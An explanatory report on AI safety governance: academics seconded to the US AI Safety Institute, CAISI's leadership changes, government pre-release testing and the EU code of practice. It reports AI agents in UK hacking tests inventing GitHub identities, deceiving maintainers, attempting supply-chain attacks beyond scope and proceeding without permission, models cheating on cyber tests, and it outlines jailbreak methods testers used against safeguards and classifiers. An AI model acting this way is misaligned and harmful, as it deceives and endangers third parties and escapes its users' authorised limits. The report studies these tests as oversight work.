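The written agreement should guarantee that the professor can return to the same job or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. Agencies should not offer borrowed staff a permanent post. Either side can end the assignment at any time, normally with 30 days' notice, and it ends at once if the professor leaves the university.

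Former officials may work for a company, but they may not try to influence the government on its behalf over a specific matter they handled in office. For example, a professor who had negotiated a testing agreement with OpenAI could later consult for OpenAI but could not argue its side of that agreement with officials. Energy Department officials said that such restrictions had led some candidates to decline a post.

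Borrowed staff can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but OPM says they cannot carry out performance reviews or discipline federal employees. Agencies varied in practice. NASA told GAO that its borrowed supervisors handled the whole review process, while the General Services Administration did not let borrowed staff supervise anyone.

The four agencies usually recruited through existing professional relationships and seldom advertised. This is quick, which matters when a new institute has tests to build, but it favours people the agency's leaders already know.

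The US government has no reliable count of the academics it borrows, in AI or any other field. GAO found that the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data and recommended a way to collect it, but the office disagreed. In the four agencies GAO reviewed, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce, and fewer than 100 people began an assignment at each agency in any year from 2016 to 2020. Outside trackers tend to follow moves other than those between universities and government. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), for example, covers former officials' ties to the AI industry.

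### Rob Reich at the US AI Safety Institute

Reich joined in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano, and was roughly the fifth person on the staff. Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change". In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), a talk he gave two months after leaving, he joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He doesn't name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the law he describes works the same way. His post was probably a detail rather than an appointment, because an agency has to pay the people it appoints.

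The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes Reich as on "public service leave" from Stanford and says his job is to consult civil society groups. It also names a second academic, Adam Russell, who directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California. Russell became the AI Safety Institute's chief vision officer, responsible for its strategy and for explaining it to outsiders. By the summer the AI Safety Institute had a total staff of 20 to 25.

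The institute tried to make tests of AI models more scientific, so that another team could repeat them and get the same result. Reich was scathing about the companies' own red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. He said that each company made up its own method and then posted the results on its website as proof of responsibility. The institute also wrote tests for particular dangers, mostly to national security, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Finally, it tried to spread these methods in the United States and abroad.

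Reich's clearest result belongs to that last category. He helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in late November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. The founders could limit membership to democracies, which would make the network easier to hold together politically but exclude China. They could instead base it on open science and admit any government that wanted to share tests for dangers that every country has an interest in avoiding. Or they could leave the principle vague and put off the decision. China was not a member when Reich spoke in March 2025, although he thought Chinese scientists had attended the first international AI summit, in Britain in 2023.

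Neither the network nor the institute placed obligations on companies. In 2023, before the institute existed, the companies had promised the White House access to their unreleased models. Reich had no part in those talks. The institute later signed detailed agreements with individual companies on how it would get access and who would see the results. These agreements made the promise workable, but the arrangement remained voluntary.

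Reich thought the companies had agreed readily because government testing was in their interest. They could say they were not judging their own models, and they might be better protected from liability if something went wrong. He worried that people would take the tests as a certificate of safety when they covered only a narrow range of dangers. His explanation also shows that the borrowed experts could write a better test but could not make a company take it or act on the result.

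The department that houses the institute has legal powers over companies. In June 2026 it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* An academic at the institute might advise the officials who use such powers, but those officials make the decisions.

Reich also wanted to use his position to help AI research mature as a profession. He compared it with biomedicine, where leading scientists called for a voluntary ban on using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on human embryos soon after its discovery. When a Chinese researcher edited embryos anyway, conferences and journals shut him out. Reich said he was still waiting for someone to name an AI developer who had faced similar consequences for breaking a professional norm but not a law. He now advises technical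 researchers to seek election to the boards of the field's main conferences, where researchers build their reputations, and he thinks the Commerce Department should not tell those conferences what to do. If he is right, a government post was poorly suited to this aim.

He left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. He had thought seriously about staying, but he was using his sabbatical for the posting, had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching in September, and didn't know what would happen to the institute. The choice was sensible for him, but it shows a weakness of borrowing staff. When an institution's future is in doubt, it most needs people who know how it works, but staff with secure jobs to go back to are the ones who can most easily leave.

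### The objections to Paul Christiano

Christiano had a more central role as head of AI safety. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, and to advise on testing methods and on reducing the risks the tests revealed.

Before the department announced his appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. Many people in these circles regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. The staff feared he would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said the department had rushed him through hiring without telling anyone, and the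 appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order had given NIST. He also sympathised with the staff. NIST is known for careful measurement, but the institute was trying to measure hypothetical risks from general-purpose models, and there were no settled methods for doing so. He wrote on X that people should welcome quick hiring because the order set tight deadlines.

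The report of a revolt relies on at least two anonymous sources, and it's unclear whether anyone resigned. Ars Technica found no public statements from NIST staff suggesting they might leave, and the department does not comment on staffing.

The objection to how Christiano was hired had more substance than the objection to his beliefs. Anyone qualified to test frontier models in 2024 was likely to have views about how dangerous they were, and a test that other laboratories can repeat limits how far those views can affect the result. The choice of which dangers to test for is harder to make neutral. Critics of effective altruism say it draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the institute's tests did concentrate on national security. However, the executive order had already asked for work on national security risks, so Christiano was not solely responsible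 for the emphasis. An open competition for the post would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but it would not have settled the argument.

Reich once sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that gave rise to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he says he has a "love-hate relationship" with effective altruists. He says AI safety advocates got little attention from policymakers when they talked about human extinction, but got more once they talked about catastrophic risk and showed security officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Reich describes this strategy without endorsing it, and he can't say who devised it. If he is right, the advocates had influenced the government's priorities before any of them took a job there.

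### Congressional fellows paid by a foundation

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit with Open Philanthropy funding, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said a funder preoccupied with catastrophic risk was in effect supplying Congress with its advisers. They feared that lawmakers would neglect present harms and might adopt licensing rules that only the largest AI companies could easily meet. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' policy work.

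Both sides had a point. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so without outside money many would have no AI specialist. But a funder can influence policy without giving fellows instructions, by supporting a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns.

There is little evidence of what the fellows changed. Congress has not created a licensing system for advanced AI, so any fellows who wanted one did not get it. They may still have influenced hearings or draft bills, but congressional offices don't normally publish the memos staff write for members. Publishing each fellow's funder and subject would at least let outsiders compare offices with and without fellows.

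### What survived the change of government

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that companies training the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The voluntary agreements remained in place. In March, Reich said that as far as he knew, no company had left them and most of the institute's staff were still there. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, and a few others had left, but he believed they had gone by choice.

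Reich was optimistic because the companies still gained from the tests and the institute had concentrated on dangers that a Republican administration would also care about. This narrow focus probably helped the institute survive, though critics of Christiano's appointment might have counted it as a fault. But Reich worried that the institute would be hurt by accident, because the new administration was dismissing recent hires across the government and an institute barely a year old had many of them.

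In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this because the core mission continued under a new name and had support from both parties. That was largely true of testing, since the centre stayed within NIST and remained the companies' main government contact for tests of their models.

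Its international work changed much more. The Commerce Department told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Less than a year earlier, Reich had helped to build a network through which governments could share methods, and he had wanted such bodies to keep some distance from geopolitics.

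The parts that lasted were those that suited both the companies and the new administration, and no law protected the rest. Reich had compared the kind of body he wanted to the Federal Reserve, which answers to elected politicians but makes expert decisions at some distance from them. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the institute had no statute or governors with fixed terms, so the government could set it up quickly and redirect it just as quickly.

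### Who has led CAISI since

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else before Burns had finished joining. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the department hired and fired him within days.

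According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the replacement was Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technical research non-profit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that he resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain it.

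Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of the centre as well. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined the government, and the Financial Express says he will serve as acting director while the administration looks for a permanent one. Unlike Reich, he is not on loan, and he has more authority than an adviser who is, but less time for any one test. The Senate confirmed him in May, and he had been in office at NIST for only a few weeks when he took on the second job, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

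| Period | Head of the institute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to early 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | White House official |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns, replaced within days | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Energy Department and MITRE |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Dean of engineering at Purdue |

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In a document of the same name, NIST still describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing, but uses "SI" where the earlier description used "AI".

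The administration was also moving control of the centre towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. Three senior officials from the centre would now move to the White House and report to them. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

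In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics feared the administration might alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. The centre's budget was only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and even OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase it.

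Either side could be right. Published test results would be the best way to tell, because outside experts could check whether the centre's conclusions became milder after the move. But the centre had stopped releasing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Without publications, outside experts have to rely on officials who speak anonymously, as they did over Christiano's appointment.

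The silence also makes the posts less attractive to academics. A professor who spends two years on loan gives up research time and hopes to return with work to show for it. Reich could at least talk openly about the network and the institute's methods. Someone who joined in late 2026 would work under White House officials and an acting director who also runs another agency, and might not be able to publish the results. Some would still accept, because few other jobs let them look at unreleased models on the public's behalf. Christiano, for example, stayed through the change of government.

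## Government testing before release

Researchers at a government institute can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced that the institute also planned to work closely with AISI, its British counterpart, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

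The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff. By the end of the year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By then the UK AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had recruited some of its leaders from Oxford and Google DeepMind.

### From agreement to private report

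A tester who has only the finished product learns little from a blocked request, because any of several safeguards might have blocked it. The companies therefore gave the institutes much more access than customers get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them. Testers could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to get past the safeguards. They could also use the unprotected model to measure how harmful a successful attack would be.

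Anthropic gave testers descriptions of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and its detailed rules on what to refuse. Testers could also see live scores from its classifiers, the automated filters that estimate whether a conversation is harmful. The scores let a tester tell which of two failed attacks came closer to succeeding, while a customer sees only that both failed.

OpenAI gave AISI similar help, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts, and disabled some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately.

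When testers find a weakness, they report it privately to the company. The company's engineers decide how serious the weakness is and fix it, and the testers try again. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week during this work, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes at critical stages. Any public account comes later and leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute says these tests are meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. These purposes can conflict if a serious weakness is still unfixed at launch. The developer will want to keep it secret until it has a fix, while customers might want to know before they start using the product.

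### What neither institute can compel

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, allow enough time to test it, fix a weakness or delay its release. The US Commerce Department has legal powers, such as export restrictions, but CAISI's testers do not decide when to use them.

Both institutes have found more partners. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine said that CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before the White House set up a wider review process that June.

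| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, plus a voluntary federal review since June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Publication | Regular posts, some on individual models | Stopped releasing its own research in 2026 |
| Budget | About eight times the US figure | $10 million a year |

Publication is probably the strongest pressure either institute can apply, and only AISI currently uses it much. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Neither institute needs an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. The same month, the two institutes published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

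### Repairs that the companies credit to the institutes

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the institutes had found and what changes the company had made in response. These accounts are more specific than most company statements about outside advice.

| Tests | Weaknesses reported | Time to repair | Before or after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Two | One business day | After |
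| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports | Not given | Tests ran before and during two launches |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | "A range", with five examples | Not given | Both |

ChatGPT Agent could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked it after its release. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says that a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

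The repair was quick, but it came after the public could use the product, so the test did not change the release beforehand. The case does show what the institute's mix of skills can add. A specialist in ordinary software security might have dismissed the two flaws, because they looked harmless until the team combined them with an attack on the model.

AISI started earlier, in May 2025, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. It tested the safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that unlock many kinds of forbidden help. Its reports led OpenAI to change the product's software and how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers. OpenAI also corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass in or out unchecked.

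OpenAI describes repeated attacks and repairs on prototypes, so it very probably made some of these changes before the launches in July and August, but it does not say how many. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the complete system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it, but AISI was working with bans switched off.

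Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks, before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that certain misleading notes in a conversation could get past an early version, and Anthropic patched the fault. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation so well that the usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

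The restructuring is the most substantial change in either account because it affected attacks that nobody had yet tried. Anthropic does not say whether it finished the work before a launch. It was still working on one of its five examples when it published them. In that example, the institutes had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards.

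The institutes' statements support the companies' accounts. NIST wrote that the two posts describe "concrete security improvements" made as a result of CAISI's work. Crediting a tester with a repair is also easier than crediting an adviser with a delay, because a repair responds to a particular report. But other testers might eventually have found the same faults. OpenAI says its biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns.

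However, the companies chose which examples to publish and had little reason to include weaknesses they had decided not to fix. All the changes they describe are to safeguards and product security. Neither company credits an institute with persuading it to postpone, restrict or cancel a model. The accounts show that government researchers can make a product harder to misuse, but not that they influence whether a company releases it.

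Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. The classifier was already running on real conversations when Anthropic published *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. A company would struggle to build such a classifier alone because much of the knowledge about which questions are dangerous is secret.

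### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's hacking tests. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models invented identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users involved.

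The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that it runs tests to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. That is reasonable, but the test was supposed to be contained. A government laboratory, like a company, can evidently lose control of a model during a test. In October AISI described security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

AISI then built the simulated hacking exercise in which Astra attacked outside targets in about 12% of runs. It based the exercise on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Other language models simulated the result of every command Astra ran, so Astra could not reach a real system.

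OpenAI published the main results in Astra's system card. The malicious actions included writing harmful code for a project outside the exercise, inventing identities to deceive the project's developers, and first making honest contributions to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on.

In a subset of runs more likely to produce such behaviour, Astra's reasoning always considered what was in scope for the exercise. Astra tried to get the user's permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which in some cases it had identified as automated.

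#### What OpenAI knew and what it changed

AISI published its own post about the test on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. But OpenAI knew the result by launch day, when it released the system card that included it. The card's change log supports this, since it lists several later revisions, none of which adds the UK findings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket based on the card, called the UK test especially relevant to open-source maintainers.

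In the post of 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The system card's summary of the test does not include this comparison. OpenAI's shorter launch announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), does not mention the test and says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope."

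Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was relying on its own tests, in which Astra did far better than its predecessor, and AISI had tested a different situation. But customers needed to know about exceptions like the UK comparison on launch day, and they had to wait more than three weeks for it.

OpenAI does not credit any of Astra's safeguards to the UK result. The most relevant safeguard is the monitoring system that checks whether an agent is going beyond its user's instructions. OpenAI says it based this on the system it uses internally and on its experience running Astra inside the company. The UK result may have strengthened the case for the monitoring system, or led to changes that OpenAI describes only in its confidential report on safeguards. It is impossible to judge whether the test changed the release, partly because it is unclear how long before the launch OpenAI received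 the result.

#### What the figures mean for the released product

The 12% rate comes from an exercise that AISI designed to be tempting, and most customers never give a model a hacking problem that others have failed to solve. The released product also has safeguards around the model. For example, OpenAI's filters restrict work that chains several exploits together for users outside the trusted-access programme.

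The people most likely to recreate the UK exercise are the vetted security workers in Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's test of simulated attacks for defensive purposes, Astra completes 7.4% of the tasks under standard access and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. The monitoring system still covers these users, but how well it can intervene depends on how they connect to the model. With one type of request, OpenAI can detect a problem and send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

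Clearer instructions nearly eliminated the attacks in that simulation. Only two occurred in 500 runs, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 70. A customer should write the limits down but not rely on them alone.

The hardest question is whether Astra acted as it did because it suspected the setting was fake. It sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes nobody can be hurt, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. AISI was still running experiments on this question when the card appeared.

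AISI also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research in a simulated company. It found no sabotage, and Astra very rarely refused to help. AISI notes that both evaluations covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

### The US review process of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided against it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final order allows the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal.

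Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, describes the review process. Federal agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners.

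The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release, which should leave more time to fix problems than outside testing often does. METR, for example, sent OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 six days before the launch. But the process covers only hacking, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a review by federal cybersecurity agencies. Biological and chemical risks still fall under CAISI's older agreements, which the new reviews may build on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

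#### Legal basis

The executive order instructs federal agencies and does not require companies to submit models. It states that nothing in its section on reviews authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release. A later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Insurers, customers and government buyers could add to the pressure if they start to expect a review.

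Events in September give this argument some support. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that the government trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked", according to a personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk" for defence. Officials who can praise or exclude a company have influence over it regardless of the order's terms. This influence is hard to check, because when a company changes a product to please an official, there is no formal decision for a court to review.

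#### Who has taken part, and with what effect

The same blog lists the US government among Astra's first testers. That testing may have taken place under OpenAI's older agreement with CAISI, which also allowed tests before release, rather than under the new process. In the system card's section on hacking ability, the only outside results come from Irregular, a private security company.

It is unclear whether the review has changed any release. According to the blog, the government also helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If so, officials influenced who could use those capabilities, but the order's test covers hacking ability, not biology, so the influence may have come through another channel.

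Outsiders may not learn much more, because the benchmark is classified and the terms of access limit what the government can disclose. Secrecy is sensible for a test that might reveal how to attack a power grid, but it also means that outsiders cannot repeat the test, as Rob Reich and his colleagues at the first US institute had hoped they could. A review could persuade a company to hold back a dangerous feature without any public sign, or it could miss the danger completely.

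### Whether voluntary testing weakens regulation

A company that already shows its models to the government can argue that it does not also need a regulator. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz thought early access could make AI products more trustworthy, but warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

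Working closely with companies can also influence the testers. A researcher who talks to a company's engineers every day may judge a weakness by how hard the engineers are trying to fix it. Like METR, AISI risks losing its next invitation if it publishes a harsh report. It is also moving into standards. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier labs most urgently need, and how it will work with industry on them. If those practices became law, companies would have helped shape the rules through an institute that depends on their cooperation.

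One argument for testers without enforcement powers is that companies show them more. If the testers could impose fines, companies might send lawyers to deal with them instead of engineers. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known weaknesses, which a regulator could have used as evidence against it. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors. Both companies say that deeper access helped the testers find more serious faults, and the repairs made in 2025 support this.

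This is a good argument for keeping some testing separate from enforcement, but a weaker one against having a regulator, because the law can also require access. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so it does not have to rely on goodwill to see trial results. Companies might be less candid if access were compulsory, but the requirement would cover those that now decline to take part, which may have the most to hide.

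Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, suggest that the 2026 voluntary testing process could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks Congress for a national law that would draw on existing state laws, have the federal government lead testing of the most advanced systems, and strengthen CAISI. Such a law would give CAISI a firmer legal basis than an executive order can. It would also benefit OpenAI by replacing many sets of rules with one, but it could weaken regulation if it were less strict than the state laws it replaced.

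A government could keep testers and regulators apart and still act on what the testers find. The institute would keep working with engineers in confidence, but would have to tell a regulator about any severe problem that remained shortly before launch. Companies might share a little less, but when a test like the one on Astra produced a worrying result, the regulator would have the legal authority to ask the company what it had changed.

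## Expert panels and academics who draft rules

AI companies can usually stop inviting outsiders to test their models, but this is becoming harder in the European Union because a group made up mostly of academics wrote outside testing into a code of practice that most of the leading companies signed. On 29 August 2026 the European Commission sent AI model developers its first legally binding questions, some of which concerned independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

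### How the EU code came to affect companies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. If a model's capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the Act classes it as having "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

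These duties are broad and don't specify, for example, how thorough an evaluation has to be, so lawmakers left such details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, invited participants in July 2024 and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Commission. Drafting began in October. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed, and the experts published three drafts before delivering the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code met the Act's requirements, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

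Each company then decided whether to sign the code, which is voluntary. Signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's mandatory duties. Other companies must show compliance another way, which may take more time and effort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. Five of them chaired working groups, and most of the five held academic posts.

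| Working group | Chair | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert | Computer scientist at a research foundation in Alicante; law professor in Frankfurt |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| Technical measures against risk | Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist at the University of Montreal |
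| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament |

The eight vice-chairs included researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. Three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

The chairs who wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had more control over its wording than an adviser normally has. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) invited constructive criticism by 30 March 2025. But the chairs needed companies to sign the code, which gave the companies some influence over how strict it could be.

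### The clause on outside evaluation

The first draft, from November 2024, would have committed companies to having independent experts test models with systemic risk before deployment. The AI Office or suitable outside evaluators could do the testing. In the third draft, the chairs still called for an outside assessment before launch but exempted models that a company could show were safe enough.

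The final text keeps the duty but allows two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is at least as safe on that risk as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

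Suppose a company wants to launch a model in October and needs an outside group to test whether the model could help with a biological attack. It publishes a call in August, but no qualified group is free. The company can launch based on its own tests, but it should require a wider margin of safety from them. A company that set very short deadlines or unattractive terms might qualify for this exception more easily, so how well the rule works depends heavily on how closely the AI Office examines the company's search for testers.

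After launch, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including to a version with few safeguards. They promise not to sue these evaluators or suspend their accounts for testing within the agreed rules. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, although companies still choose which applicants to admit.

The drafts show how the wording changed but not whose comments changed it. Companies had reason to want exceptions, and so did anyone who doubted that there were enough qualified testers. METR's recent workload suggests that this doubt was reasonable.

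The clause has already affected how officials describe the law. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluation, including organised attempts to find weaknesses, but its text leaves room for a company to do this internally. The code is much more explicit about using outside experts. If a company that had not signed the code challenged Virkkunen's reading, a court might have to decide whether the academics' clause describes what the Act requires of everyone.

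### Who signed and what they must do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

The safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a written framework for managing severe risks, give the AI Office a report on each covered model, monitor the model after launch, and report serious incidents. Most frontier labs already did some of this voluntarily. The main difference is that a regulator now receives the documents and can ask whether the company followed them.

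Enforcement started slowly. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. According to the European Commission, it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A developer that ignores a binding request for information, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. Just before these powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its practices matched the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

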